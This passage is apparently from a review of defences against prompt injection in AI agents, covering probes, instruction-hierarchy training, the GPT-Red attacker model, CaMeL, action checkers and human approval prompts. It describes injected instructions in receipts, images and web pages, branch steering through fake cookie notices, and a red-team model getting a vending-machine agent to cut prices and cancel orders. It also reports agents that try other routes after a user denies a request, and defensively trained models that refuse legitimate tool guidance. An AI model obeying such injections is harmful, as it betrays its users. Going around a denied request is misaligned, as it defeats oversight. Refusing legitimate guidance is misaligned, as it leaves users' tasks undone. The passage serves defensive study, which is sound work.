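steered activation = *a* − α × *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*, and α sets the strength of the push. If α is too small, the model still obeys the injection, and if it is too large, the answers get worse. ARGUS, the researchers' full defence, deals with this in three stages:

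1. A probe checks whether the input seems to contain an injection. If not, the model runs as usual.
2. If it does, the software steers the activations in a direction chosen to do little harm to the answer. After the first token, it pushes only as far as necessary to bring the activation well onto the user's side.
3. Another probe checks the result and replaces the reply with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

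| Input | Injections obeyed, no defence | Injections obeyed, ARGUS | User's question answered correctly under attack, no defence | User's question answered correctly under attack, ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.1% | 0.1% | 30.9% | 46.3% |
| Video | 28.2% | 0.1% | 25.4% | 37.8% |
| Audio | 12.6% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% |

The defence didn't change accuracy on inputs with no injection, and it added only a few milliseconds. The same method also works for pictures, video and sound.

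The test was easy, though. Every injection was an instruction to print a random string, and in the image tests it appeared as black text on a white block beside the picture. Nobody revised the attacks to get past the probes, and the models had no tools to misuse. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which specially computed text evaded detectors that rely on activations, so attackers may be able to get past these probes too. ARGUS also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out commercial models don't usually provide.

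### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can instead train the model to follow the ranking of roles more reliably. In Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI researchers define this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, as a procedure. Start with every possible response, then go through the sources in order: system, developer, user, tool. At each source:

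new set = responses in the current set that also satisfy this source's instructions, if there are any; otherwise, the current set

A tool result therefore can't override the user. But under a literal reading of this rule, the model should follow any instruction in a tool result that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. For example, a user's request to file a receipt doesn't conflict with an injected instruction to also send an email. The attack by Chen, Tsai and colleagues similarly adds a request without telling the model to abandon the user's task. The ranking also depends on how text is labeled, and an uploaded receipt is part of the user's message, so an instruction inside it may be given the user's rank.

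A model trained to follow the hierarchy may learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. They used simple tasks that a short program could grade. Another model wrote the conflicting instructions and revised them after trying them on the model being trained.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 88.2% of attacks by human testers who adapted to it, up from 63.8%. Its scores in science and mathematics held steady. However, its answers won 66% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, down from 71%, and a measure of users' preferences also fell slightly.

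### GPT-Red and Anthropic's browser defences

OpenAI took this approach much further with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models and doesn't release. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. One round works like this:

1. The software picks an ordinary task, a defending model and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password.
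2. It lets GPT-Red edit one piece of outside content that the defender will read, such as an email, a search result or part of a web page.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version.
4. The software rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The defender carries on with its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
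6. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

In some rounds, GPT-Red's final attack must be a picture, which it makes with an image generator. The picture might be an advertisement on a web page or a scanned document that still contains the facts the user needs. In one case, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee shop receipt, much like those an expense assistant handles, containing a web address for sending out stolen data.

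OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 successfully in 84% of scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

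OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Its most striking result is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes as the user. For an agent that reads strangers' content, the indirect results matter more:

- In a repeat of the competition scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time.
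- GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for the original competition.
- On the hardest sets of indirect attacks, which OpenAI had also kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

The model's resistance extended beyond its training, but unevenly. Sol also did badly in OpenAI's message board test, even though it had trained against one of the strongest automated attackers available. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages, so the gains may be smaller there.

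Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. When it expanded its Chrome extension, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, it said that it plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. Classifiers scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive screen elements, and change Claude's behaviour when they find an attack. Human testers look for attacks that these two defences miss.

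Anthropic measured the combined effect with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques already known to work.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely helped, while the improved ones prevented more than three-quarters of the remaining successes on every model. That is a better record than the detectors in Zhang and colleagues' study, but Anthropic's attacker relied on known techniques, and the company doesn't report false alarms here. It described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. (Later Claude models have much lower rates in Anthropic's tests.)

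### When the user needs the outside instruction

A model could resist every injection by never acting on anything it reads, but it would then fail at many ordinary tasks. For example, a supplier may explain by email that payments must include an order number, and an assistant that ignores this will send the payment without it.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found that existing defensive training makes models more likely to ignore legitimate instructions in tool results. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and finish the task without further help. The website requires a verification code, which the agent can look up with its tools. The original model finds the code and finishes the task, but the model with defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers attribute this to training that repeatedly penalises models for following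 instructions in tool results and seldom rewards them for following legitimate ones.

Their alternative, RAISED, starts by having the model invent tasks that can be completed only by following guidance from a tool. The model solves these tasks, then writes injections to insert into the tool results. A copy of the model learns to behave as though the injection weren't there:

training loss = difference between the original model's predictions without the injection and the copy's predictions with it

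Both versions contain the useful guidance, so training does not teach the copy to ignore it. The copy also trains on some inputs with no injection, which keeps its ordinary behaviour close to the original's.

The table shows results for Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google. SecAlign++ is an earlier training method, and PromptGuard 2 is a detector. The first three columns use AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. The last uses AgentDyn, where outside content may include instructions the agent needs.

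| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 60.0% |

SecAlign++ and RAISED stopped almost the same share of attacks, but SecAlign++ lost 16 percentage points on the AgentDyn tasks, while RAISED lost less than two. PromptGuard 2 more than halved the attack success rate, but agents using it completed far fewer of their users' tasks under attack. An operator who measured only attack success would miss both drops in task performance.

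The researchers tested only text injections, which they set in advance and did not adapt to the defence. The results are therefore good evidence that blanket distrust is avoidable, but weaker evidence that RAISED would stop a persistent attacker.

### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Defences often look strong until somebody designs an attack for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave their attackers plenty of computing power to propose attacks, score the results and revise the best attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

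Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- **Prompting.** One defence marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
- **Training on a fixed set of attacks.** Meta SecAlign, a model trained with the SecAlign++ method, went from 2% to 96%.
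- **Detectors.** Three of the four let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary company procedures, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag harmless text.
- **Hidden checks.** A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this check and 95% with it.

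These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often ordinary attackers would. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they attacked each defence separately. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But their result for Meta SecAlign is a warning that RAISED's 1.0% may not hold against a determined attacker, because it comes from the same kind of fixed test.

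Training has improved the most since then. Nasr and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training had made image classifiers meaningfully resistant only when the attacks kept adapting during training, and only to the kinds of attack it included. GPT-Red, which Milad Nasr also co-authored, applies that lesson on a large scale. Automated attackers have improved too. In one set of tests in the 2025 study, humans collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nine months later, GPT-Red did much better than people on the competition scenarios, although Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still think of kinds of attack that it doesn't.

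Persistent attackers still succeed, but they need more attempts against the more resistant models. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues attacked Claude Opus 4.7, the median successful attack took 17 rounds of revision with 32 candidates in each, or roughly 540 queries. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median was a single round. An operator who notices hundreds of strange requests from one account could stop the longer attack before it succeeds, unless the attacker practises on a separate copy of the same model. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are newer than the models in that study and may take even more effort to attack.

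## Can the system block the action when the model is deceived?

Defences outside the model can stop a harmful tool call without detecting the attack that caused it. But someone must decide in advance which actions are acceptable, which is often difficult.

### Narrow permissions and capped losses

The simplest of these defences is least privilege, which means giving an assistant only the access it needs. An assistant that only files receipts, for example, would not be connected to the employee's mailbox. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less wherever possible. It also suggests replacing general tools with narrow ones. One common command for finding files can also run code on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a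 search tool that can't run code.

Separate credentials help put this into practice. If the agent has its own account instead of using the employee's login, the operator can let it prepare payments but not release them, and can close the account without locking the employee out. The operator can also see in the log which actions came from the agent.

Narrow permissions can still allow harm when combined. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent with tools only for finding and moving files could copy sensitive files to a public network drive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents try alternative paths after a user denies a request. Its participants had also seen agents exceed their instructions without crossing any permission boundary. A limit is therefore more reliable if it covers an effect, such as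 money leaving the account, and not just one tool.

Limits on recipients and amounts work this way. A company that caps each payment also needs a daily limit, because small thefts can add up:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

With a hypothetical limit of $1,000 a day and an account check every five working days, an attacker can take at most $5,000 between checks. The payment service has to control the limit, not the agent.

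Delay and rollback both give people time to correct a mistake. Rollback suits records with a version history, which the agent can edit immediately, while a delay before sending is more useful for emails. The delay only helps if a person or program checks the waiting messages, and it makes the assistant a poor choice for urgent work.

### Fixing the plan before reading

A deceived model can still misuse the permissions it has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore propose the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

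| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though a malicious request can still affect the choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside content | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
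| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside content | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models | Falsify the values that the program handles |
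| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a specific request | Influence that request |

Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, one malicious file could make the model collect and send other files. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. The malicious file can still be included in the email, but its author could have achieved that by sending a real invoice.

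These patterns make agents less flexible. For a coding agent, the safest design in the paper reduces outside documentation to a formal list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for each name. This would stop most injections, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and they recommend building agents for specific jobs.

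### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern and also tracks where each piece of data came from. It works like this:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program for the whole task. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool result as a variable.
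3. When the program needs a fact from a piece of outside text, it sends the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer becomes another variable.
4. The interpreter labels every variable with its sources and with restrictions on its use. A value that the program computes from other values keeps their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies. For example, a policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

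An injection that reaches the quarantined model can't send instructions back to the privileged one. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it can only change the value of a variable. The program therefore protects the choice and order of tool calls, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity. The labels and policies deal with harmful values inside those calls.

### Paying an invoice from a photograph

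Suppose an employee uploads a photograph of an invoice and types, "Pay Harlow Print for this." The company lets an invoice supply the amount but not choose the payee. In a version of CaMeL whose quarantined model can read images, the privileged model sees only the typed sentence and writes a plan like this:

payee = the entry for Harlow Print in the supplier register

amount = the total that the quarantined model reads in the photograph

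pay(payee, amount)

The labels show that the payee came from the employee's request and the company's register, and the amount from the photograph. The payment policy accepts a payee only from those first two sources. It accepts an amount from a photograph if it is a positive number below $5,000.

The real total is $480, but the photograph also contains an injected instruction. In the worst case, the quarantined model obeys it completely.

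| What the injected instruction requests | What happens |
|---|---|
| Email the supplier list to an outsider | Nothing, because the plan has no email step |
| Pay a different company | Harlow Print still gets the money, because the payee comes from the register |
| Report the total as $48,000 | The interpreter stops the payment, because the amount is over the limit |
| Report the total as $4,800 | The company pays $4,800 |

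The design guarantees who receives the money but not that the amount is right. The amount can be wrong without an injection, since a supplier can print the wrong total and a model can misread a smudged digit. To catch the $4,800, the company needs another source for the amount, such as its own purchase order, and a rule that the two must match.

Even the guarantee about the payee depends on several conditions. The harness must treat the photograph as outside content, although it arrives in the user's message, because these designs treat whatever the privileged model reads as the request as trusted. An earlier injection must not have altered the register. The request must also name the supplier. If the employee types only "Pay this", the plan has to take the name from the photograph, so the text of the invoice would determine the payee. The policy should then stop the payment or ask the employee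 to confirm the name.

### What CaMeL stopped and what it cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original results on AgentDojo, stopped nearly all the attacks and kept task performance comparable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in task performance. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents, in which one agent coordinates several specialists, and ran 949 attack cases for each model and configuration. They switched on no data policies, so the results show what fixed plans achieve without them.

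| Model | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL happened when one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction, which the coordinating agent correctly treated as data. But it then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The theft from Grok's wallet exploited the same weakness.

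The extended version keeps instructions and data in separate fields when agents communicate, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Using several agents that are each secure on their own doesn't provide this protection.

On a second benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks and no attacks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Extending CaMeL to the whole team reduced success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for handling each tool's output before the tool returns anything. The researchers had to add descriptions of every output format to get reasonable results.

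Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks arrive, how good they are and what they cost. On average, CaMeL pays for itself if:

share of tasks attacked × fall in attack success × loss per successful attack > fall in task success × cost of a failed task

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack and a failed task costs $5 of an employee's time. With the averages for all five models, CaMeL breaks even when a successful attack costs about $8,500. For the two strongest models, which resisted nearly all these attacks unaided, it breaks even at about $89,000.

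But those were standard attacks that didn't adapt to the model. The persistent attacker that Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated got GPT-5.5 to make an exact tool call in 47% of cases. If CaMeL stopped all such attacks, it would break even at about $1,400, given the task losses of the strongest models. These rough estimates combine results from different benchmarks, but they suggest that CaMeL could easily be worthwhile for an agent that makes large payments and probably wouldn't be for one that drafts replies.

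### Agents that read screens

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer. Such an agent normally looks at the screen, acts and looks again, so each step depends on pixels that an outsider may control. A privileged model that is barred from seeing untrusted content therefore can't look at the screen to choose the next action.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the privileged model write a plan with many branches for possible screens before it has any information about the actual screen. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the current screen, and another quarantined call checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter uses the yes-or-no answer to choose the next branch. The vision model also supplies the coordinates for clicks.

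These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one, while a related design that consults the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

The paper's main result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure allows five attempts at each of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With one attempt, the protected agent completed 28%. The higher figure also depends on being able to identify the successful attempt, and outside a test an operator can't make a payment five times and keep the best result. A limit of 15 steps per task also reduced the unprotected agent's overall score to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1%.

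The paper reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, when the protected agent had three attempts. On its first attempt, the protected agent completed 51 of the 339 tasks that software could grade, while the unprotected agent completed 60.

Policies are also harder to enforce when the model acts by clicking on a screen. A tool for sending email has separate fields for the recipient and the text, so the interpreter can check each one. A click has only coordinates, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is underneath. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their system without data policies.

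An agent that follows a preset plan is still open to branch steering, in which false information on the screen sends it down a branch that the plan already contains. For example, a typical plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. Researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model returned its coordinates. The agent clicked it and went to a site of the attacker's choosing, without taking any action outside the plan.

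Researchers tried checking the model's answers against the page's underlying code and against a second vision model. The code check blocked one kind of advertisement but not another, and the second model had trouble telling false notices from real ones without rejecting too many of both. Computed pixel changes got past even the strictest combination of these checks. A fixed plan still rules out any action it doesn't contain, which is a considerable improvement on an ordinary screen agent. But where a service offers a payment or email tool, an operator gets better protection by connecting that tool than by letting the agent click through the website.

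### Acting on a false belief

Branch steering shows that a model can do harm without following anyone's instructions. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies this problem more generally. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. It makes the answer wrong when it occurs in a caption, but in an agent it can also supply the missing reason for an action. If the model mistakes a page for the supplier's official site, it may enter the company's password there, much as Comet entered payment details in Guardio's imitation shop.

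Their design, which they call evidence-carrying agents, doesn't accept the model's own statements as evidence. Each type of action has a list of conditions. Before an email can go out, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the text must match the user's intention, and the rules must allow the attachment. Separate programs check the page's code, the text in the image and the accessibility information, and issue certificates for what they find. Ordinary software then decides:

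- If acceptable certificates cover every condition, it allows the action.
- If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it asks.
- If the evidence contradicts the action or lacks a required source, it blocks.

The researchers give an upper limit on the risk that an unsupported claim gets an action allowed. In simplified form:

risk ≤ chance that the list omits a necessary condition + chance that the software has a way around the check + sum of the chances of wrongly certifying each unsupported condition

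The main advantage is that an operator can measure these chances separately. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions for 12 new tools, it found only 46% of those that experts had identified. The lists became complete after further testing and an expert's approval.

In the most realistic tests, the system extracted its evidence from actual content:

| Test | Unsafe actions allowed | Harmless tasks completed |
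|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks with images, page code and accessibility data | 0 of 140 | 100% |
| 120 tasks in a browser | 0 of 85 | 85.7% |

With 95% confidence, the true rates of unsafe actions in these two kinds of test are below 2.7% and 4.3%. The paper also reports no unsafe actions in 7,488 recorded tasks, but that test assumed perfect certificates, so it shows only that the decision rule works as written. By comparison, a safety warning in the prompt let through 51% of the unsafe actions that came from injections and 86% of those that came from false beliefs in the same recordings.

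The certificates are the weak point. When the system consulted only one source of evidence, 40% of the false-belief attacks succeeded. Attacks aimed directly at the checking programs succeeded in 15% of cases before the researchers made four fixes, and in none of 1,700 afterwards. But the researchers designed those fixes for these kinds of attack and don't claim that the system would resist new ones.

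A certificate also doesn't establish that the content is true. It can confirm that the invoice shows $4,800, which would catch a misreading by the model, but it wouldn't catch a supplier's printing the wrong total. The purchase order is still necessary to check for that.

### A checker that never reads the attack

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to check each tool call. This model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier calls. It doesn't receive the web page or email the agent has just read, so an instruction there can't reach it directly. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user asked for. If a check fails, the second model sends the agent an explanation,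 and the agent tries once more.

With AgentVisor, attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time on average, and task completion fell by 1.45 percentage points. The most effective indirect attack against an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. The other six indirect attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence, so they were a much easier test. When there was no attack, tasks took about 1.4 times as long with AgentVisor as without it.

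AgentVisor loses far less usefulness than CaMeL, but it gives no comparable guarantee because its decisions depend on a model's judgement. It also doesn't check the agent's second attempt before it runs. Blocking suspicious calls outright would be stricter, but in one test it reduced the share of users' tasks completed under indirect attack from 67% to 13%.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang got much worse results from model-based checking. In their tests, GPT-5.4 approved 99% of unsafe actions, and the best variant still approved 79%. One likely reason is that their checker read the untrusted content. Their attacks were also different, and many involved false beliefs. Ying and colleagues tested only text, so the two studies don't show how reliable a checker like AgentVisor would be with images. If an employee writes "Pay the attached invoice" without naming the supplier, the checker also has no payee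 in the request to compare with the one in the call.

### What a person needs to see

Asking a person to approve a tool call works only if the person can tell what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so an approval request that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

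The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
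| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last kind of prompt quotes the user's original restriction and states that the attachment contains raw invoice data. More information clearly helped. It is less certain that rearranging it helped, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each arrangement.

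Even with the best approval prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and turned down one legitimate request in seven. They might do worse at work, where an employee may approve harmless requests for months before an attack. In the study, half the requests were unsafe and each session lasted about 20 minutes. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of an employee's day.

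Some users switch the prompts off to avoid that burden. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the software had approved the actions automatically, in some cases because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the user trusts the agent, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

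Having users write their own rules in advance doesn't solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided case by case approved 40% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task. In the study's initial sample, users' own rules performed worse, blocking 25 percentage points less of this overreach than case-by-case prompts did.

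Confirmation prompts should therefore be rare enough that people read them. Zhang, Zheng and Yang would keep human confirmation for payments, credentials, deletion and messages to outsiders, most of which are hard to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation if it isn't. Even within these categories, software can approve routine cases. The company in the invoice example could let small payments through if the amount matches the purchase order, and ask the employee only when it doesn't. The prompt should then show the payee, the amount, where each came from, and the photograph as the model received it.

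Some attacks would still get past a careful reader. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a draft can carry stolen data in invisible characters, and that reviewing a message is much harder through a voice assistant. They also warn against exempting emails to coworkers from review, because such an email could ask the coworker to approve a dangerous action even if it leaks nothing.

Hossain and colleagues also tested software that does part of the reviewer's work. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, without relying on the agent's own account, and compares these records with the user's restrictions. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, including those for which its records were incomplete, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.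 The software could stop many violations before they reach a person, but only if the user has stated the restriction.
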